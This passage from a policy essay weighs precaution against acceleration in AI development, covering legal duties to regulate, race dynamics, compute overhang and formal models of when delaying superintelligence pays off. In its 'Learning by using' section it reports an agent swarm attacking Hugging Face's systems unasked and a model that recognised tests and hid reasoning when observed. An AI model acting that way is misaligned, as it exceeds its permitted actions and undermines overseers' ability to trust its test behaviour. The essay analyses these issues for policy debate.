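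The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a precaution must be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. A measure is consistent if it passes the same test that people used to justify it, with the same standard of evidence and level of harm. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the measures that pass.

Suppose the test is that governments should prevent any irreversible catastrophe for which scientists can describe a credible mechanism. This test supports the rule about human approval, because there is a credible path from runaway self-improvement to a permanent loss of control. It would count against the rule only if someone could describe a credible path from human approval to an irreversible catastrophe. Delaying a cancer drug by a few months would be terrible for the patients, but it would not be an irreversible catastrophe in this sense. A ban that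 governments enforced by bombing data centres in nuclear-armed countries would fail the test, because the bombing could start a nuclear war.

Steel answers the charge of incoherence, but someone still has to choose the standard of evidence. If the standard is low enough, people can oppose almost any measure by describing how it might lead to catastrophe. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base the principle on what contemporary societies wish to avoid rather than on a moral duty. On their view, it would be natural for the public, and not only experts, to have a say in setting the standard.

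Sunstein is also less hostile to precaution than some who cite him. As Druzin and colleagues point out, he accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thinks regulators can act on such risks with less evidence than usual and keep a large margin of safety, but should achieve it by the cheapest means.

Another objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm would dictate every decision. Suppose that 10 million billion people could live in the future, and that some activity has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing all those lives. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. On this reasoning, a far-fetched story about the end of the world could outweigh a medical programme that would certainly save 9,000 people, and a clever enough person could block any activity by inventing such a story.

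Defenders of precaution answer by ignoring threats below some level of plausibility. Jeroen Hopster of the University of Twente reports that scholars who disagree about almost everything else agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Another limit concerns the scale of the harm. LSE's *Risky Business* recommends a version of the precautionary principle by Rupert Read and colleagues that separates systemic, global risks from local ones, so an intelligence explosion could trigger it but a faulty delivery robot would not.

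The objection is weak against the general argument for precaution, because the probability of an intelligence explosion is not tiny. It is stronger against particular measures. If one small company stops its research while everyone else continues, the probability of catastrophe may change by one part in a million or less. Justifying that sacrifice by multiplying so small a change by trillions of future lives is the kind of reasoning the objection criticises.

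Delay may also be a catastrophic risk. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses, but argues that the same systems might quickly produce vaccines, perhaps even a universal one that would also work against natural viruses. It makes the same argument about asteroid strikes and other threats to human survival. This is a fair reason to consider the risks of delay alongside those of development. But ten years without superintelligence would add only ten years of exposure to asteroids, and a less general AI system might be enough to design the vaccine. A critic who claims that delay is the greater danger would need to show that these other threats are large during the delay itself and that only the restricted systems could deal with them.

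### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. They say that treaties and courts have extended precaution from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it is now a general principle of international law as a result. They also invoke the right to life, which they regard as binding on every state.

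The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that governments must take care to protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats". A government can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as waste-collection sites near people's homes, requiring states to regulate how they are licensed, operated and supervised. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so under this argument each government would have to make its AI developers take precautions.

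Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival and about how likely that is. Druzin and colleagues think this disagreement makes the precautionary principle relevant, because lawyers developed it for uncertain threats. They cite a 2001 World Trade Organization ruling on asbestos, under which a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. They also cite a 2011 opinion by the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Warnings from leading AI researchers would probably meet both standards.

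But the asbestos ruling only gives a defence against a trade complaint to a government that already wants to regulate. It does not oblige any government to act. The seabed opinion does impose a duty, but on states that sponsor deep-sea mining. Applying that duty to software takes a further step.

Druzin and colleagues also report legal authority against their position. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice did not accept that a precautionary approach shifts the burden of proof. In some cases the European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues admit that the strong form of the principle does not yet have enough international support, but they think it logical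 to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who know most about their own products.

The law therefore gives a state good grounds to restrict AI research even when the evidence is disputed, but it is much less clear that a state must do so. When Druzin and colleagues wrote, the international human rights system had not yet dealt with AI as a threat to human survival. They also leave open what form regulation should take. A government might claim to meet its duty by testing models and funding safety research, without restricting development at all.

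Druzin and colleagues also reply to John McGinnis, who argued that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about the danger. They answer that international law calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of protection, and that this is a different test from whether the protection is worth its cost. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but a government choosing a policy still has to weigh the protection against its cost, as McGinnis does.

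### The case that precaution holds AI back

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that governments should not apply the principle to AI. They propose an "innovation principle" instead. They hold that most new technologies benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and rely where possible on markets, existing law and the courts. They would add targeted rules where these are not enough and the possible harm is more than minor.

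Castro and McLaughlin's best evidence is the harm they attribute to past caution. They say that bans on genetically modified crops raised food prices and led to forests being cleared for farmland, and they cite research suggesting that the crops could have saved thousands of lives in African countries that delayed approving them. They also recall privacy campaigners who warned in 2005 that radio chips in American passports would become "terrorist beacons". The United States adopted the chips, and Castro and McLaughlin say that the feared tracking never happened.

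These examples show that precaution can do harm, and that people often overestimate the dangers of new technology. But they all involve mistakes that people could notice and correct. Castro and McLaughlin accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, because mistakes there can be catastrophic. They reject it for AI because they think the idea that AI could threaten humanity is nonsense. They quote a technology executive who compared that idea to someone accidentally building a space station from Lego. So their disagreement with supporters of precaution is largely about the facts. If they came to believe that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, their reasoning about nuclear power would apply to AI too.

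ITIF repeated its opposition in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), a short statement published that December to introduce an article by Castro. It calls today's AI systems powerful tools, not autonomous threats, and says that proposals for a ban rest on speculation. Castro recommends that governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. His position has softened slightly since 2019, when he and McLaughlin listed as unwise a proposed safety board that would audit, monitor and license major algorithms. The new statement supports auditing and monitoring but does not mention licences.

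ITIF published this eleven months before METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. An intelligence explosion is still a forecast, but there is now some evidence that the process behind it has begun. Monitoring and audits would be useful if smaller failures gave warning of larger ones, but much less useful if a system went from harmless to uncontrollable within a few months, unless auditors could see inside the company and had the power to stop the work.

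## The argument for promotion

Accelerationists want AI to improve faster than it already does, which goes further than opposing a ban on superintelligence, as ITIF does. They argue that faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner, that a country which slows down loses its lead to a rival, and that an intelligence explosion would be gentler if it started early. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong, and some people who accept the first two still want AI to slow down.

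### Cures, incomes and school lessons

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for accelerating AI for the sake of people alive today. He expects it to bring billions of people faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He gives little weight to claims about the far future because he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of AI over a billion years. He points out that experts on housing policy, who have plenty of data, still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years.

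This conflicts with Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that humanity could spread through space and number more than 10^23 lives. On that view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving billions of lives through faster technology. Barnett replies that this is true of an asteroid, which might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but that AI systems that destroyed humanity would still exist and might build a civilisation and spread through space themselves. He therefore compares the eight billion people AI might kill with the same eight billion it might save. But this comparison leaves out their future grandchildren, whose existence we can predict without forecasting a billion years ahead.

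Barnett also argues that almost every story in which AI exterminates humanity assumes an extraordinarily capable system, which could do just as much good. If it can invent molecular machines that kill everyone, it can probably invent machines that repair ageing cells. He's right about what the system could do, but people get the cure only if the system does what they want, while the catastrophe needs no such condition. His argument therefore shows how large the benefits could be, but gives little evidence of how likely people are to get them.

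In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a biologist by training, expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, make them safer and more effective, and find treatments for diseases that have never had one. His company sells AI models, and he admits that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up medicine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* guesses that a century of technological progress would more than double average income. It adds that people tend to spend more on safety as they get richer, so wealth that arrived before the worst dangers could make a society more careful.

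Politicians may well undervalue all this. *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, observes that harm done by AI makes headlines, while nobody counts a drug discovered three years late as a harm of regulation.

Some of the benefits, however, don't depend on more capable models. *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také* (2026), an opinion piece in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, argues that much of the harm from slowing AI falls on the poorest people. It cites a 2024 World Bank study in which secondary-school pupils in the Nigerian state of Edo spent six weeks in an after-school programme with an AI tutor and their teachers, and progressed as far as other pupils do in a year and a half to two years. The result is remarkable if it holds up, but the pupils achieved it with 2024 models, which the piece itself says were far weaker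 than those now included in basic subscriptions. Halting the training of stronger models would not take away the AI tutors or teachers that pupils elsewhere need for such lessons.

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that even if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on finding new uses for today's. She thinks these models alone could still transform science and medicine. Businesses have a lot of catching up to do. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's claim to have solved 377 open questions in mathematics with the columnist's bank, whose chatbot can't sort out a transfer of funds. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, also distinguishes between using AI more widely and making it more capable. According to The Indian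 Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026), he supported Amodei's proposals for slowing the most advanced models and in the same post asked the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI".

Better models would probably help to find new drugs, but Amodei notes that a candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects a surge in candidates to overload it. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval, a model that halves the discovery time gets it to patients two years sooner, while a reform that halves the rest saves four years. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated control groups in place of some volunteers. Some of these methods need better AI than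 we have, but regulators could already write the standards.

The largest hopes, such as reversing ageing, seem to need more capable systems. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested speeding up specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose models. Barnett replied that agents able to do many jobs would matter far more, because medicine depends on whole industries. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed large plants for liquefying helium, which medical research would not have built. He added that general agents are risky because they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

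If Barnett is right about this, slowing general-purpose AI would postpone the greatest benefits. His example suggests that the benefits might be delayed by less than the slowdown itself, because the plants and factories also take time to build. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time, since people would hardly forget about something so valuable. The benefits would then still come, but too late for anyone who died in the meantime.

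### Learning by using

Barnett also argues that speed is compatible with safety. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. He believes that AI becomes safer in the same way, and that a halt would mostly interrupt this process. As evidence, he cites recent language models, which have become better at following instructions and keeping to their rules. He sees no reason to suspect that they are only pretending to comply, beyond the bare logical possibility.

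The evidence has become less reassuring since he wrote that in January 2026. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes Amodei on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. All this makes good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence than Barnett took it to be, though it doesn't prove that the model had a hidden plan.

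The Hugging Face incident fits his account in one respect: people discovered the attack, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. But a commenter called titotal had already objected to him that if society adapts to a technology as it spreads, adapting must be harder when the technology changes very quickly. This objection seems right, and an intelligence explosion would make adapting harder still, since software quality doubles about once a fortnight by the end of Chan and colleagues' worked example.

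Some people who want fast progress have come to support pacing for this sort of reason. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) has the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Failures cause delays too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for a little more than two weeks amid cases of the company's agents behaving in unintended ways. A worse accident could easily lead to a longer stop than the safeguards would have required.

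### The race

American officials talk more about competing with China than about curing disease. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected any significant slowdown, arguing that the United States must not give up its lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The investors Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made a related argument in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups and said that America's technological supremacy depends on those start-ups. Their firm makes its money from start-ups, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion.

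This worry also has a domestic version. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, suspects that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. According to El Espectador's column, rules could do this because Google or OpenAI can pay for auditors and lawyers that a new company can't afford. This is a good argument against badly designed rules, but a poor one for developing AI faster. Sacks himself told OpenAI and Anthropic that they should slow down if their unreleased models really are dangerous.

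The international argument is one of Amodei's reasons for calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He imagines an AI system equivalent to a country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that an authoritarian government with such a system could make its repression permanent.

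An intelligence explosion would make even a short lead more valuable. Suppose one country is three months ahead when AI research reaches ten times its earlier speed. Those three months would then amount to two and a half years of progress at the old rate, which is close to Amodei's example.

To benefit for long, the leader would have to turn that gap into lasting power within three months, before the follower reaches the same point. New weapons take time to build, however clever the designer. Mint's columnist expects a winning company to lead for a month or two before others catch up, perhaps with a better method or by hiring the winner's staff. The lead has regularly passed from one company to another. The columnist also says that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind American ones, while Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American position.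 If the gap is only a few months, the rivalry argument is much stronger, because a year of American restraint would be enough to lose the lead.

Even if winning helps a country only when it can control what it has built, giving up some care to move faster can still be worthwhile. Suppose a country that takes its time has a 50% chance of coming first and a 95% chance of controlling its system. Its chance of both is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If hurrying raises the chance of coming first to 80% and lowers the chance of control to 80%, the chance of both rises to 64%. With that 80% chance of coming first, hurrying leaves the country worse off only if the chance of control falls below about 59%.

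Those figures hold only if the rival does not react. If it hurries too and the odds of coming first return to 50%, our country's chance of a controlled victory is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, lower than if neither had hurried. The calculation also counts a rival's victory as no better than a loss of control. Anyone who thinks that losing control would be worse has a reason to stop hurrying sooner, unless the rival would be even more careless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the general danger as a race to the bottom, in which whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety gets ahead and more conscientious competitors lower their standards to keep up.

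So rivalry is a reason to stay ahead, which a country can do without going as fast as possible. Amodei credits export controls on chips and chip-making machines with a major part of America's lead. He wants to tighten them and slow down at home, which would be what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much too short for that. He would pause AI research at once, try to reach an agreement with China, and resume only if that failed, going no faster than necessary to avoid losing.

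### Starting early to soften the peak

The last argument for speed is that an intelligence explosion would be slower if it started sooner, which resembles Goertzel and Pitt's case for investing in AGI early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse present starting sooner as one of several ways to make the fastest period more manageable, alongside building a lead and regulating. The argument depends on overhang, meaning unused computing power or know-how that lets progress jump when a restriction ends or a missing piece arrives.

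Suppose that a single idea separates today's models from a fully automated AI researcher, and that existing chips could run 100,000 of these researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Automated research would then begin with 100,000 researchers if somebody found the idea today, 625,000 if it took two more years, and almost 4 million if it took four, so a later discovery would cause a bigger jump in research capacity.

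MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to software. If people make the easy improvements now, fewer are left for the machines, and the feedback loop reaches the limits of the available hardware sooner. They estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it about 3 times as effective each year, so the effective total grows 13.5-fold a year. As a rough comparison, if automated research becomes possible when this total reaches 13.5^3, or about 2,460 times today's level, that takes three years at current rates. If a deliberate push doubled the yearly gain from algorithms, from 3-fold to 6-fold, the total would grow 27-fold a year and reach that level in about 28 months.

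We assume that software algorithms can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as they are today. This figure is MacAskill and Moorhouse's very rough estimate of how many times more efficiently people learn than language models do.

| When automated research begins | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months from now | 36 | 28 |
| Computing power for running models (today = 1) | 15.6 | 8.8 |
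| Software improvement still possible | 3,700-fold | 1,400-fold |

With the push, the explosion starts with 44% less computing power and has less room to grow. This is an advantage if the peak would otherwise be steep. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden think a software-driven explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

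However, the push uses up only a small part of the room for efficiency improvements. It reduces that room from 3,700-fold, or about 12 doublings, to 1,400-fold, or about 10.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the true limit is probably far beyond the efficiency of the human brain, in which case the push would use up an even smaller share.

The push also takes away almost eight months of preparation, and in this example the gentler explosion can't make up for all of that time. By month 36, when automated research would have begun without the push, both paths have the same number of chips, but the early path has better algorithms because machines have been improving them for almost eight months. Since both paths also have the same chips from then on, the early path reaches every later level of capability sooner. The explosion itself may last longer, but the total time before any dangerous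 level is shorter.

An early start therefore makes sense only if a month during the explosion is worth more than a month before it. If the explosion began eight months earlier and lasted four months longer, each month during it would have to be worth twice as much as a month before it. That could be true for some safety research, because researchers would be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones, with capable AI to help them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the benefit of a longer period of excellent AI advice before the hardest decisions. The same is unlikely to hold for legislation or building new institutions, which, as they stress, need years of lead time.

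*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the chip version of the argument. It calls racing ahead suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. Even for someone less certain of this, losing eight months of safety research is a serious problem if that research is far behind, and a slightly lower peak does not help much if nobody can control the system when it gets there.

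The example also assumes that companies buy the same number of chips however fast their models improve. But companies buy chips because models earn money or are expected to. Faster progress would bring in more money and more chips, which would restore some of the peak that the early start was meant to flatten. Slower progress would lead companies to buy fewer chips, so a delay would build up less overhang than the growth rate of 2.5 times a year implies. The early-start argument is strongest against a short halt to training with a known end date, since companies would have good reason to keep stockpiling chips and ideas until it ended.

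## What a delay costs and what it must buy

More capable AI might save people who would die if it were delayed. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe enough to make up for those deaths. The reduction needed depends partly on whose lives count. In the simplest case, only people alive today count.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a safe launch of advanced AI would save people from the things that now kill them, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch the system now, and let m be the share of today's people who die each year and whom AI would have saved. Without a delay, each person's chance of surviving is 1 − p. After a delay of T years, a share mT of them have died. The others survive the launch with a probability of 1 − p + d, where d is the amount by which the delay has cut the risk.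 The delay saves more people than it costs if

(1 − mT)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

Solving this for d gives the break-even condition:

d > mT(1 − p)/(1 − mT)

With m = 0.75%, a two-year delay and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the right-hand side is 0.015 × 0.9/0.985, or 0.0137, so the delay has to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, from 10% to 8.6%.

The formula also limits how long a worthwhile delay can be. A delay cannot reduce the risk by more than p, so it cannot be worthwhile on this count once mT exceeds p. If m is 0.75% a year and p is 10%, the limit is about 13 years. If p were only 1%, even a two-year delay would be too long.

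Is 0.75% a reasonable figure for m? Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. So m = 0.75% assumes that AI would prevent practically every death, including those from car crashes and wars. It is really an upper limit. The required cut shrinks almost in proportion if AI would prevent fewer deaths (the risk at the start is again 10%):

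| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Six-month delay | Two-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 7.3 points |
| Half | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 3.5 points |
| A tenth | 0.03 points | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

Drug trials take years, but that is no reason to lower m further. If cures reach patients ten years after the launch, delaying the launch by two years still delays the cures by two years, and two years' worth of patients miss them. The delay does less harm only if people use the time well, for instance by finding treatments with existing models or by reforming the trials.

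The formula treats all deaths alike, which makes sense if AI would give everyone a very long life. Suppose instead that AI would give the people it saves ten more years each, while a catastrophe would take forty years from the average person. A two-year delay would then need to cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### When future people count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the essay that Barnett disputes, counted everyone who might ever live and so gave a very different answer about delay. It concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Even on its most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years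 would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as from a rise of one percentage point in the chance that humanity dies out first.

At that rate, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.0000002 percentage points, about one seven-millionth of the reduction needed when only living people count. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should always choose safety over speed.

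He did not extend this conclusion to people who care only about those alive now. For them, he wrote, extinction would shorten some six billion lives by an average of forty years, a terrible disaster but one comparable to poverty or disease. If advanced technology might let people alive now live for a very long time, anyone with this view would have to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe.

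### Bostrom's timing model

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and live about another 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the risk that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33%.

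The 97% is easy to misread. It compares an immediate launch with no launch ever, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk if waiting would reduce it. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and works out how long to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
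| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and the rate of progress is between these extremes.

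To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which is more than three times the actual rate. Real deaths come mostly in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 2 percentage points. At his death rate, waiting that year breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait. At the real rate, 0.75%, a cut of only 0.6 points is enough. Putting the real rate into his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today would age during the wait and die at a rising rate, but on his other assumptions the best wait is surely years rather than months.

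Bostrom also tests what happens if people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. Years in the distant centuries then lose most of their value. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years, but it changes back if life after the launch is twice as good. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. When Bostrom allows for this, the waits get only slightly longer, because he assumes that the value of extra years falls quite slowly.

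He suggests moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing before using it widely. During the pause, researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker models, and can use it to help with their work. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and then slower. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. If he is right about this burst of progress, a late delay reduces the risk more than an equally long early one. But researchers must be able to contain the system while they study it, and in an intelligence explosion a company that pauses may lose its lead very quickly.

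An average also hides conflicts of interest. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, that person gains from a two-year delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.13 percentage points. Someone with a 5% yearly chance of dying breaks even only if the delay removes the whole risk. Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst off favours an earlier launch, since poor, old and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait.

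In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed until a system is ready, but Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also deliberately leaves out future generations, whose interests led him to the opposite emphasis in 2003.

### Income against extinction

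Economists have studied the related question of how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% historically in the United States, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the 1%. The choice is how many years to run the AI before switching it off and keeping the gains.

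An extra year of AI brings 10% more income but a 1% chance of losing everything. The risk is worth taking as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly income. Americans value it at about six times (roughly $250,000 against $40,000 of yearly consumption). This ratio rises as they grow richer, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should stop running AI when it reaches ten.

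How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The ratio then climbs so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and with a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk of extinction each year, they should not run it at all for either value of γ.

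Jones also considers a single risk at the moment of adoption. He compares a world with AI to one that never uses it, where incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The largest risk worth taking is:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

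When γ is 2 or 3, wealth alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite income justifies only a small risk of extinction. Medical advances that lengthen lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying.

Like Bostrom's 97%, these figures compare AI with no AI, and Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. His numbers can also show how far a delay must cut the risk to make up for the lost income. Suppose a person has 40 years left, faces a 10% risk of catastrophe and gets no medical benefits from AI. On Jones's scale, a year of ordinary American life is worth 6. If γ is 2, a year with infinite income is worth 7, and a two-year delay must cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If γ is 1, a year with 55 times today's income is worth 10, and the same delay must cut the risk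 by about 1.6 percentage points. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to pauses and later found an error in the code. The corrected version shows that a pause is best in some cases.

In Jones's models, giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, it lowers the acceptable risk, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result differs from Bostrom's of 2003 because the alternative to taking the risk in Jones's models is to give up those longer lives for ever, whereas a delay of a few years gives up very little of them.

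### Learning before adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the misuse of a new technology in different sectors of the economy, a less drastic danger than extinction. They assume that society does not know at first how harmful the technology is, but learns over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

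Delay can be justified if people learn enough from it. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but has a one-in-ten chance of doing irreversible damage worth 300. Adopting it at once is worth 100 − 30, or 70, on average. If a year of small trials would reveal whether the technology is harmful, people could give up one year's benefits and adopt it only if it proved safe, which is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, on average. If the trials would teach them nothing, waiting is worth only 90 − 30, or 60, so adopting it immediately is better. Irreversibility also matters, because if people could easily undo the damage, they could learn just as well by adopting the technology and dropping it if it proved harmful.

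Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, a result they call paradoxical. A more powerful system brings more benefits, but it also does more harm if people discover its faults only after everyone depends on it. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of faster growth.

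In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applied equally to every sector would help but would usually not be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively recommend combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. These findings concern the use of AI and give less guidance on whether to train a more capable model. They support delaying training only if training itself could do irreversible harm or if companies would inevitably use the resulting AI model.

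### When speed lowers the total risk

In the models so far, waiting does no harm beyond ordinary deaths and lost benefits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that halting technological progress can be dangerous too. In its basic model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe depends on the level of technology, so faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity needs 50 years to get through a stage with a 0.2% risk each year. The total risk is about 10%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. If progress stopped partway through, the 0.2% risk would recur every year until a catastrophe eventually happened.

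This works only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. Richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk could rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

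However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the basic result covers only an acceleration of all technology together. It does not cover, for example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases. An intelligence explosion would probably be uneven, with AI advancing faster than the laws, defences and control methods that make it safe. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft, raises Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that extra researchers and computing power help unsafe AI more than safe AI.

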